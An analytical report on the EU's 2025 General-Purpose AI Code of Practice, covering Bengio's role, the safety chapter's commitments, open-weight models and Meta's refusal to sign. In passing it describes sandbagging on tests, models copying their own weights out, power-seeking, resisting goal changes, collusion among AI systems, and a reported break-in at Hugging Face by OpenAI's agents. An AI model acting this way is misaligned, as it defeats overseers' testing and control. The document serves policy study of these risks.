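In November 2023 Bengio signed letters arguing that voluntary codes would not be enough, because one company could break them. Less than a year later he was writing a code himself, but this one was backed by law. The codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy had proposed would have replaced binding duties, whereas the 2025 code describes one way to meet duties that companies can be fined for breaching. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), from interface, draws the same contrast with the safety commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul and with the G7's Hiroshima process, neither of which is backed by such a law.

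Bengio's description of the code fits this explanation. In February 2025 he said the code should create a level playing field among providers and encourage innovation in AI safety, according to Bertuzzi. A level playing field addresses part of the worry he had in 2023, because a company loses less by being careful when its rivals have the same duties.

The drafters were in a weaker position because signing the code was voluntary. If no large company had signed, their work would have looked like a failure. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the aim was to give companies "enough to get them to sign". But companies that refused to sign would still have had to comply with the law.

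### What Bengio has said about the code and the Act

In the same MLex article, Bengio predicted that the drafters would face heavy pressure as the code neared its final form, amid efforts "to dilute or even eliminate the AI Act". He also rejected some of the criticism of the draft.

When the final text came out, Bengio and the other eight safety chairs called their chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world", though they were judging their own work and there were few others to compare it with. Most of their joint statement concerned what the Commission still had to do. They wanted it to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They recommended a dedicated channel for whistleblowers in AI companies, because existing law left gaps that the code could not fill. They also asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for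 the Act as a whole. They suggested recruiting as Britain's AI Security Institute does, by approaching leading researchers directly and offering much higher pay than is usual in government.

The most pressing request from Bengio's group concerned the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The group cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it, add other criteria or make it easier for companies to contest their classification. If the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged, companies well behind the frontier will have to meet duties that the code spells out for a handful of leading firms, which would strengthen the industry's complaint about burdens.

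In November 2025 Bengio told an audience in London that countries and companies needed to coordinate how they manage AI risks to avert disaster, and that they could use the AI Act as a model (Hersey, 2025, *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says*). He also wanted governments to require developers to be more transparent about how they manage risk, which is close to the purpose of the code's safety reports. At the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, a panel that included Brando Benifei discussed the code as a possible standard for other countries (Digital Watch, 2026, *How the EU's GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance*). The London remark and the panel both came before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, so they were recommendations of the rules' design, not their results.

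## What does the code's safety chapter require, and how does it treat open weights?

The safety chapter consists of ten commitments for companies that sign the code and develop a model with systemic risk. A signatory must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test each model against that limit, and go ahead only if the risk stays within it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, leaves the choice of limit to the company, which must justify it to the AI Office. The same commitments apply to closed and open-weight models. But several common safeguards stop working once anyone can download a model, so a company that plans to publish its weights must address most dangers before release.

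The European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is adequate, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But the drafters noted that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

### The framework

Commitment 1 requires a company to write a Safety and Security Framework covering all its models with systemic risk. The framework sets out how the company will judge whether a risk is acceptable and which safeguards it will add at each level of danger. The company must also estimate when it will build a model more dangerous than any it has now, and state whether governments or other outsiders have a say in its decisions to proceed. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before releasing it. It must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy and review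 the framework at least once a year.

Several developers already had documents like this, such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and OpenAI's preparedness framework. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), the founder of SaferAI, a group that rates these documents, described the companies as "cherry picking" among practices, so that none was better than the others on every point. For companies without one, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers sample wording with blanks to fill in. It comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

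### The four risks

Commitment 2 is to identify the risks that a model poses. Four of them are compulsory, whatever the company thinks of their likelihood:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model could enable attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by making it much easier for people without expertise to produce them.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
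- Cyber offence: the model could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance by finding flaws in software and writing the code to exploit them.
- Harmful manipulation: the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised messages.

The company must look for other systemic risks too, but it may conclude that a given model has none, which it can't do for the four listed risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds that these four are mostly traditional AI safety concerns and that the list hardly mentions fundamental rights, except under manipulation. That is a fair description. A company could therefore examine discrimination, decide it is not a systemic risk of the model, and stop there.

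The compulsory list still covered more than the companies' own frameworks, none of which dealt fully with all four risks in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's omitted loss of control.

Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download, had asked the drafters to shorten the list. Its comments on the March 2025 draft, *EU AI Act*, called cyber offence "by far the most concrete" of the four risks and suggested that developers could share the cost of testing for it. The comments said the other three presented open developers with "an impossible challenge" because nobody had rigorous methods for measuring them. The drafters kept all four. They eased the problem by accepting rough estimates of risk, but developers must still set measurable limits for each one. The break-in at Hugging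 Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 makes loss of control harder to dismiss as speculation, but there is still no agreed way to measure it.

The company writes scenarios for every risk, describing how the harm could happen. One for cyber offence might describe a small criminal gang that uses the model to find flaws in hospital software. Campos considered this a major change. Apart from Meta, companies had almost never published the scenarios behind their limits, so outsiders could not tell whether the limits made sense.

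### Testing the model

Under Commitment 3, the company analyses each risk. It gathers background information, such as research literature and records of past incidents. It also tests the model and works out, step by step, how each scenario could lead to harm. It then estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

A test that misses an ability can lead a company to release a model it would otherwise hold back. The testers must therefore try to bring out everything the model can do, using at least the skills and tools of the people who might misuse it. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly when it detects a test. Where appropriate, they should have access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The drafters considered 20 business days enough time for most evaluations.

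Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than a comparable one or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. They must have expertise in the particular risk and be financially independent of the company, which must give them adequate access, time and computing power. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the AI Office has held a workshop on how to judge evaluators' qualifications and independence. After release, the company must also give free access to an adequate number of outside evaluators. It may not retaliate against them if they follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

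Campos pointed out that an evaluator who criticises a company may lose the next contract. He expected the code's protections to reduce this problem but not remove it. The company still chooses who tests the model before release, although it has to explain the choice to the AI Office.

The final estimate can take several forms. Campos gave the example of a company stating that, with its safeguards in place, there was a 1 to 10 percent chance of someone using the model to kill more than a thousand people. He thought laboratories had avoided publishing such figures for fear of bad publicity. The code also accepts a single word such as "moderate", so one company can give a numerical range and another an adjective, and both comply with the code.

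### A model close to its limit

Commitment 4 requires the company to decide whether the risks are acceptable, using risk tiers and a safety margin. A tier is a level of danger that the company defines by what a model can do. For each of the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and at least one must be above the model's present level. The safety margin allows for the possibility that the model will improve after the tests, that the tests understated its abilities, or that safeguards will fail.

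Suppose a company tests a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks with 100 simulated break-ins, and its framework sets thresholds at 50 and 80, numbers the code doesn't prescribe. A model that completes 50 reaches the middle tier, where the company accepts the risk only if it has filters and customer checks that skilled attackers can't get round. If the model completes 80, the company won't release it.

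The company's new model completes 44 break-ins. With its earlier models, outside testers using better tools managed up to eight more than the company's own staff. The company also plans to connect the new model to new software, which should add about two. It therefore adds a margin of ten, for a total of 54, and must treat the model as having reached the middle tier.

The company can't release the model in that state. It has to add safeguards and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. Filters do not change the score of 44, but they make the ability harder for a customer to use, so the second round has to test the filters. If skilled attackers fail to get past them, the company can judge the risk acceptable and release the model, giving its reasons to the AI Office. If the attackers succeed, the company can improve the filters, retrain the model or offer it only to vetted customers,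 and repeat the process.

A margin of five would have put the model at 49, just below the tier. The company might still have to act, because the same commitment covers risks the company can reasonably expect to become unacceptable soon.

The company might want to move the middle tier from 50 to 60 instead. The code lets a company update its framework if it records how and why, and the company must send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. This is looser than CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded when it said that limits fixed in advance prevent a company from adjusting its tolerance before a release. Campos recalled that Anthropic had narrowed one of its security standards ten days before it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, so that the standard no longer covered threats from insiders. He suspected that the company was not ready to meet the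 old version. Under the code, a company could still make such a change, but it would have to justify the new standard to a regulator that can impose fines.

### The company as judge of its own risk

Many criticisms of the chapter concern this freedom to choose. AI Frontiers contrasted it with aviation, where the American regulator tolerates less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, but conceded that regulators could not yet set such figures for every risk from AI. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds too little practical guidance on turning requirements such as measurable tiers into a working system.

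GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that providers had "considerable discretion" over their evaluations. Their methods, baselines and reports differed so much that the AI Office would struggle to compare them. Most evaluations covered only the public version of a model, not the versions for trusted users, which may have fewer restrictions. These findings matter more because one of the chapter's vice-chairs came from GovAI.

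In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that companies decide what "safe" means, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices that would leave companies free to make them. Her complaint is partly misplaced for signatories, who must justify their limits to the AI Office and keep a record of key decisions in case it asks. It applies better to what the public can see, because a company has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

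The AI Office also depends on the companies for most of its evidence. In a November 2026 open letter supported by Stuart Russell, three campaign groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. They argued that the heaviest duties rest on the providers' own declarations (summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Outsiders can check some of this. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) sorts 1,188 questions and tasks from 19 existing benchmarks under the code's four risks and runs them on 18 models. It tests each item in its original form, reworded with the same intent, and as part of a longer scenario in which the model acts as an agent. The models' overall grades range from B+ to F+. The dashboard lets people compare models on the same tests, which the companies' own reports do not.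 It can't replace the companies' estimates, which also depend on unreleased model versions and on safeguards that outsiders don't see.

Leaving the limits to the companies was defensible in 2025, when no regulator had numbers of its own to set. But it weakens the level playing field that Bengio wanted, because a company with a lax limit can release a model that a more cautious rival would hold back. The main corrective is the requirement that frameworks and tests be "state of the art", which the drafters defined as going beyond best practice. Campos thought the AI Office could take up a good new method and require it of companies within eight to twelve months. The Office would have to notice the method first, though, and in the statement they published with the European Commission's final text, the chairs warned that nobody there was assigned to monitor the frontier and said they wanted a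 special unit to do it.

### Safeguards, reports and incidents

The safeguards fall under two commitments. Commitment 5 covers safety, meaning the model's behaviour and what people can do with it. The company can choose its methods, but they must hold up against people who try to defeat them. Commitment 6 covers security, mainly against theft of the model's weights. At a minimum, the company must plan for attacks by insiders and by a group of about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million. The drafters counted AI models as possible insiders, since a model might try to copy itself out of the company's systems.

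Commitment 7 requires the company to send the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It must also describe how it intends the model to behave, including which requests it should refuse, and enclose the test results and the outside evaluators' reports. For each relevant evaluation, it adds at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. Campos liked this as an easy way to check the tests, though he admitted that the Office can't verify that the samples are random. If the Office believes that the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but the company must still give its reasons for going ahead by the time of release.

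A company does not have to publish a summary or use outside evaluators for a model that the code calls "similarly safe or safer", meaning no riskier than a comparable model. The comparable model can be one that was on the market before the code appeared, even though nobody assessed it under the code, provided the company knows it well and has no reason to think it unsafe.

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for risk within a company among four roles. A board committee oversees the process, and the executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks they create. Another executive, who runs neither, supports and monitors them, and an audit function checks whether the system works. Campos considered this the largest change from existing practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies the four roles as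 the part of the commitment most in need of clarification and provides a checklist for them.

The same commitment deals only weakly with whistleblowers. Earlier drafts contained protections for them, but the final text mentions not retaliating against employees who report dangers to the authorities only as one example of a "healthy risk culture". Campos called the loss of the protections one of the code's biggest failures and guessed that a large company had pushed for it. The text also refers to the EU's general whistleblower law, but Soder and Prović (2025) pointed out in *From Code to Compliance* that this law would probably not protect employees in the United States.

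Commitment 9 requires the company to report serious incidents. After learning that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A company has to take near misses into account when it assesses risks, but a near miss alone does not start any of these deadlines.

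Commitment 10 requires the company to keep detailed documentation of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years and to show it to the AI Office on request.

### A closed and an open-weight model compared

The code has no separate chapter for open-weight models. Companies that sign it and train a model above 10^25 FLOP make the same ten commitments whether or not they publish the weights, and none can claim the open-source exemption. Publishing the weights does change how each measure works in practice.

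| Step | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Own limits and planned safeguards | The same, with safeguards that suit publication |
| Identifying risks | The four risks, and any others | The same, with more weight on how easily people can remove safeguards |
| Testing | Attackers who use the company's service | Attackers who can also retrain the model on their own computers |
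| Deciding | Can count filters and customer checks | Can count mainly on safeguards inside the model |
| Security of the weights | Until the company deletes them | Until the company publishes them |
| Monitoring use | Can log activity on its own service | Relies on public sources and reports, except on its own service |
| If the risk proves too high | Can restrict or withdraw the model | Can stop offering downloads, but copies remain |
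| Model report | By release, then updates | The same |
| Responsibility inside the company | Four roles | The same |
| Incident reports | Same deadlines, with its own logs as evidence | Same deadlines, often with little evidence |

If a company offers the model that scored 44 and counted as 54 only as an online service, filters and customer checks can make the risk acceptable. But anyone who has the weights can run the model without those protections and retrain it to comply with dangerous requests. The code requires safeguards that withstand "fine-tuning attacks", and it requires companies to consider how they release the model. An open developer of such a model therefore can't rely on filters, and it has to withhold the weights unless it finds refusals or other safeguards that survive retraining.

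The code offers such a developer some alternatives, though none is equivalent. The developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns some of it. It can give others tools to protect the products they build. It can also release the model in stages, for instance by "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". Offering the model as an online service first lets the company see how people misuse it before releasing the parameters, which cannot be undone.

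Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 shows how such an interval can arise. Meta released the model in September 2026 without saying whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Meta has not signed the code, but a signatory in the same position would very probably have to reassess the risks and update its report before opening the weights, because publishing them changes what people can do with the model.

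Developers can still monitor a model after publishing its weights, but they learn less. The drafters suggested watching software repositories, known malware and public forums, collecting reports from users and paying people who find flaws. An open developer can do all of this, but it can't see what someone does with a private copy, and the first sign of a serious misuse may be a police or press report. However, outside scrutiny is easier to arrange than with a closed model, because any researcher can examine the weights without asking for access.

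Openness makes the biggest difference when a model has to be withdrawn. If a risk is unacceptable, a signatory has to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. An open developer can delete its download page or change the licence for future versions, but neither step affects a criminal who already has a copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the code's approach as safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model. For open weights, the commitments amount to this in practice, although the drafters did not write them as a separate set of rules.

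Commitment 6 requires a company to guard a model's weights "until its parameters are made publicly available for download", even if it intends to publish them. The company might decide against publication after seeing the test results, and a theft before then would take that decision away from it. The duty ends with publication because theft is no longer a risk once anyone can download the weights.

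Under a related exemption, a company need not meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Each strong open release therefore reduces the number of closed models that companies have to guard. The rule is harder to apply when a model is weaker than the open one at programming but stronger at biology, and the drafters did not explain how to compare them.

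These rules favour closed companies, as LeCun could fairly complain, but they don't ban open models. A company may publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if the abilities that remain after someone removes the safeguards are within limits the company sets itself. Open developers lack guidance on how much evidence they need to show this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chairs, has a section on the particular challenges of open-weight models, and a similar section in the code would have been useful.

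### How much of Bengio's thinking is in the chapter?

Loss of control, the danger Bengio and LeCun disagree about most clearly, appears throughout the text. It is one of the four compulsory risks and explains the rules on sandbagging and on models as insiders. Companies must consider a model's "propensities", meaning what it tends to do, as well as what it can do. The drafters' examples include misalignment with human intentions, disregard for the law, power-seeking, harmful resistance to changes in its goals, and collusion with other AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the list of risk sources closely fits the problems of AI agents, particularly collusion and learning new tasks.

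These tendencies count for less when the company decides whether to release the model. The risk tiers must be based on capabilities and "may additionally incorporate model propensities". Capabilities are easier to measure, and a model that recognises a test can hide a bad tendency. Tiers based on capabilities are therefore more cautious, but a very capable model with no harmful tendencies can still reach a limit. LeCun, who doesn't expect machines to want to dominate, would presumably see the resulting safeguards against loss of control as wasted effort. His argument matters less for cyber offence or biological weapons, where the harmful intention can come from the user.

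The chapter is weaker on models that a company uses only internally, which is where a loss of control might first occur. AI Frontiers said the code does not cover such models, while Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argued that the Act may cover unreleased models. Commitment 4 applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it, which supports Andrš's argument for companies that have signed. But the model report is due only at release, so the AI Office might receive no report on a model that is never released.

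Bengio has asked for considerably more than the code requires. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* that he wrote with Hinton and other researchers, says governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems and to halt it if dangerous abilities appear. It also calls for security that can withstand hackers working for states. Under the code, a company notifies the Commission of a large model and later sends in its framework and report, but it doesn't need permission to train or release anything. It must plan for state hackers only if it expects them to attack. The drafters could not have introduced licences, because the Act has none.

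The *Science* article also called for developers to be legally accountable for harm that they could have foreseen and prevented. The code creates no such liability, and its drafters stated that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This makes sense because a reporting system works badly if companies fear that each report will be used against them in court. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but in February 2025, while Bengio was still working on the code, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. People harmed by a model therefore have to rely mainly on national law and the EU's general rules on defective products. The fines that the Commission can impose do not compensate them.

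## Why did Meta refuse to sign the code, and do its reasons hold?

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the final code appeared. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Kroet reported his claims that the code brought "legal uncertainties for model developers", that it contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and that this over-reach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and stunt European companies that wanted to build on them.

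Kaplan did not cite any specific measure or article. Comparing the code with the AI Act shows that he was right that a few measures go beyond the Act, but he exaggerated about the rest. He was mostly wrong about uncertainty, because a company that signs the code has more legal certainty than one that doesn't. He offered little evidence of harm.

### Meta's earlier complaints

In September 2024 Meta published an open letter with Ericsson, Spotify and other companies, accusing the EU of "inconsistent regulatory decision making" on AI and warning that Europe was falling behind. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* found few specifics in it. Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, was puzzled that the companies did not explain what was inconsistent. He also noticed that Meta was the only big name in AI among them.

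Their one concrete complaint was that Europe's data protection authorities had caused "huge uncertainty" about what data companies could use to train models. Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, thought they had a point, since EU data protection law is unclear about collecting data from the web and national authorities had reached different conclusions. Meta had a direct interest, because it had stopped training on Europeans' data after a request from the Irish authority. But the code of practice does not deal with data protection, so signing it would not have affected this problem.

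Kaplan told an audience in Brussels in February 2025 that the draft code contained unworkable and technically infeasible requirements. The drafters then merged or cut many of the safety commitments. They also removed a measure against memorisation, a model's tendency to store and repeat passages of its training text, from the copyright chapter, as noted by Communia (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain. Meta therefore turned down a shorter text than the one Kaplan had first criticised.

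### Do the measures go beyond the Act?

The European Commission's standard answer to this charge, given in its questions and answers on the final code, is that the code "does not impose obligations" and neither creates new ones nor extends existing ones. That is correct in the sense that nobody has to sign. But Kaplan's complaint was that companies that do sign promise things the Act doesn't require, and this can only be checked by comparing each measure with the Act.

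| What a signatory promises | What the Act asks | Does the code add anything? |
|---|---|---|
| To set out its copyright policy in one document and assign responsibility for it | A policy for complying with EU copyright law (Article 53) | Only the form |
| To collect only lawfully accessible works when it crawls the web | The same | Hardly, since EU law allows commercial data mining only of such works |
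| To build in safeguards against output that infringes copyright | The same, with no mention of output | Yes, on a narrow reading |
| To give rights holders a way to complain | Nothing specific | Yes, though it costs little |
| To have outside experts evaluate the model, with exceptions | Evaluation, including adversarial testing (Article 55) | Yes, as a general rule |
| To proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable | Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks (Article 55) | Probably not |
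| To report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days | Reports of serious incidents "without undue delay" (Article 55) | Yes, but the Commission reads the Act in much the same way |

Lawyers have argued both ways on whether the code's copyright commitments go beyond the Act. Clifford Chance (2025), a London law firm, says the promise to collect only lawfully accessible content is in line with Article 53. A note on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, concludes that the code "tightens" the Act's requirement, citing the complaints mechanism. It also says the safeguards on output require more than the Act does, because a company has to act against infringement rather than just manage the risk. Both firms are probably right, since they are mostly discussing different measures.

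Of the copyright measures, the one on infringing output is the hardest to judge against the Act. A policy for complying with copyright law should arguably cover every way a company might break that law, including a model reproducing most of a protected novel. But Article 53 singles out only opt-outs from data mining, and infringing output usually appears in a finished product, which another company may have built. The drafters softened the measure by asking only for "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards.

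Kaplan's case is better on outside testing. When the first draft appeared in November 2024, The Decoder pointed out that the Act does not provide for it and that only the preamble touches on it. Samwald, Bengio and the other drafters cite Article 55 and Recital 114 as the legal basis for their evaluation commitment. The recital mentions adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", which leaves the choice to the company. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it can't create a duty. The drafters made outside testing the rule and let companies justify exceptions, which is a good safety measure but goes beyond what the Act requires.

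His case is weaker on the rule that a company may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Article 55 already obliges companies to mitigate systemic risks, and a company that can reduce a grave risk only by withholding the model can hardly comply if it releases it. The code also lets the company set its own limit on acceptable risk. Without the code, the company still judges first what is acceptable, but it has no agreed procedure to point to if the Commission disagrees.

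Refusing to sign may achieve little, as the rules on incident reports show. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists harms such as deaths and disrupted infrastructure, but not cybersecurity breaches. The code's drafters added those. The European Commission (2025) also considers serious breaches covered by the Act's own duty to report, including cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the company's systems, according to guidelines it published on the same day as Kaplan's post. Meta can dispute that reading in court, but it can't avoid it by not signing.

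"Far beyond" is therefore too strong. Most of the additions concern how a company does something the Act already requires, and Article 56 tells the AI Office to aim for a code covering "at least" the Act's duties, which allows for more. Some critics thought the drafters had asked for too little. Members of the European Parliament complained to Henna Virkkunen in March 2025 that the draft confused the capabilities that put a model in the upper tier with the risks its provider must then assess (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). They thought this narrowed what the law made mandatory.

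Kaplan could have made a stronger version of his argument. The think tank interface observed that the voluntary code shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. If officials come to treat every measure as the normal way to comply, additions such as outside testing will in practice bind companies that never agreed to them. That would be a fair complaint, but a company can challenge the Commission's reading of the law whether or not it signs the code.

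### The position of a company that doesn't sign

A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's rules. According to the European Commission's guidelines, officials will focus on whether it keeps its commitments, and may count those commitments in its favour if they set a fine. The Commission also promised not to fault signatories in the first year for not yet having put every measure into practice.

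A company that has not signed the code has the same duties under the Act, but it must show that it complies by "other adequate means" and report its measures to the AI Office. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code. It says such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. The Irish law firm William Fry calls proving compliance this way "a far from simple task".

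Suppose Meta tests a new model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold with its own staff only. A signatory would have to show that the model was no riskier than a comparable one, or that it had searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Meta could instead cite Recital 114 to argue that internal testing was appropriate, and explain why its tests were good enough. The AI Office could accept this, ask for more evidence, or evaluate the model itself. If it still disagreed, it could require further measures and fine Meta for not taking them, and Meta could then go to the EU's courts. A fine of 3% of Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion would be nearly $5 billion.

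Kaplan had a point about uncertainty, because companies that sign still face some. Adhering to the code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the AI Act. The safety chapter repeatedly uses words such as "appropriate" and "state of the art", and nobody can be sure how the AI Office will apply them. In the copyright chapter, the European Commission (2025) reminds signatories that they must check their policy against each member state's copyright law and may be liable if they don't. A company could follow every copyright measure in the code and still lose a lawsuit. The AI Office will also review the code at least every two years.

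None of this is a good reason for staying out. The vagueness comes from the Act itself, which requires "adequate" cybersecurity without defining it, and copyright law applies whether or not a company signs. A revised code applies only to companies that sign the new version, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. A recital in the safety chapter also encourages other methods if a company can show that they are equally effective and more efficient.

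A large company could still sensibly refuse if it expected to fight over what the Act means. Signing would mean publicly accepting the drafters' reading of Article 55, and the company could then hardly argue that the article requires less. If it refused, it could argue from the Act alone. Meta has the lawyers for this, unlike most smaller companies. But Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, noted that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That accusation is exaggerated, but the Commission did put pressure on companies to sign.

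### Harm to European companies

As evidence of harm, Kaplan pointed to other companies' complaints. In his post, quoted by the investor website TipRanks, he mentioned the "stop the clock" letter of early July and named Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP among its signatories.

The letter is weak evidence about the code, because the companies sent it a week before the final text appeared. They wanted a two-year delay to the Act. Most of them are customers of model developers, and they were also worried about the rules on high-risk uses, which the EU has since postponed. The letter is good evidence that European industry found the Act burdensome or confusing, which is a different claim from Kaplan's.

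Mistral signed the code after asking for the Act to be delayed by two years. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* named it among the European AI companies that had recently made that request, which the Commission declined. Mistral evidently thought the Act was coming too soon, but that the code was the easiest way to comply once the Act applied.

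The claim about companies that build on models is doubtful for another reason. Much of the transparency chapter is meant to give those companies information about the models they use, and in 2023 the association of smaller digital firms asked for binding duties on model providers. Companies that build on models would still suffer if a provider kept its models out of Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which work with images as well as text, from the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. But that was a year before the code existed, and the underlying dispute was about data protection.

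### Who signed

The Commission's first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had 26 names, Euronews reported. By then Google and Anthropic, which had not stated a position when Kaplan posted, had joined OpenAI. The table follows the Commission's list as of September 2026.

| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the code: the best-known developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha |
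| Signed the code: others | Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Domyn, Almawave, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, and the large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek |

In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. By September, eight small organisations, such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, were no longer on the list and one had joined, but no large developer had left. The eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed organisations that develop no general-purpose models.

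Google signed the code even though its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that departures from EU copyright law and slower approvals could hold back AI in Europe. His complaint is close to Kaplan's about scope, but Google decided it was better off signing. OpenAI has since used the code much as the Commission intended, publishing an account of how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code, according to Daws's *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026). Signing does not give companies immunity, and by October 2026 the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported.

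### Copyright or safety?

A company can sign individual chapters of the code, so its choice partly shows what it objects to. xAI accepted the safety chapter, rejected the other two, and criticized the code for "overreach", TechInformed reported. xAI therefore found the rules on copyright and documentation harder to accept than those on catastrophic risk, even though the safety chapter is by far the longest and most demanding.

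Meta had the same option and refused everything, so its choice doesn't show which chapter it objected to most. There are reasons to suspect the copyright chapter, which applies to every general-purpose model, whatever its size and licence. The only specific complaint in the 2024 letter was about training data. American authors had also sued Meta over books it took from pirate libraries to train Llama. A judge ruled mostly in Meta's favour in June 2025, but the company still had reason to be careful about promising where its data came from.

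The output measure is also harder to meet for a developer that publishes weights. A company that runs its own service can filter out passages that match a protected book before they reach the user. Downloaded weights don't include such a filter, or the user can switch it off. The open developer has to change the model itself, for instance by removing repeated texts from the training data so that the model memorises less. Dropping the measure on memorisation therefore mainly helped closed companies, since an open developer may have to do much the same work anyway to meet the output measure.

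The remaining copyright duties are easy for such a developer to meet. Slaughter and May, another London law firm, lists them as a ban on infringing uses in the company's terms, a contact point and a complaints procedure. Llama's terms already forbade uses that infringe other people's rights. Developers of open-source models need only warn users in their documentation that infringing uses are banned.

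The code's safety chapter may have mattered just as much to Meta. Kaplan spoke of "frontier AI models", the only models the chapter covers. The chapter requires safeguards to survive retraining, which is hard to ensure for a company that gives away its most capable model, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's own safety framework also did not cover loss of control as of July 2025, so signing would have required the company to add a risk that its chief AI scientist did not believe in.

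Neither chapter made signing impossible for open-weight developers. Mistral, which built its reputation on models that anyone can download, signed, as did IBM, Black Forest Labs and Pleias, which also publish weights. For models below the systemic-risk threshold, the code requires little of them beyond copyright measures, particularly if their licences qualify for the open-source exemption, which Llama's does not. Mistral is a weaker comparison for the largest models, because it sells some of its best ones only as a service, and a company can sign comfortably if it can always choose to keep a risky model closed. Meta was more exposed in July 2025 because it had already published a model that the Act presumes to carry systemic risk. Kaplan did not make this argument in his post, but it explains Meta's reluctance better than anything he wrote there.

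### From asking for codes to refusing one

In 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules on models, and start-ups such as Aleph Alpha and Mistral pressed for the law not to regulate models. Two years later there was a code, but Meta, the largest open-weight developer, refused to sign it. This does not show that Meta changed its mind, because most of those who had asked for codes in 2023 were not among those who refused, and Aleph Alpha and Mistral both signed.

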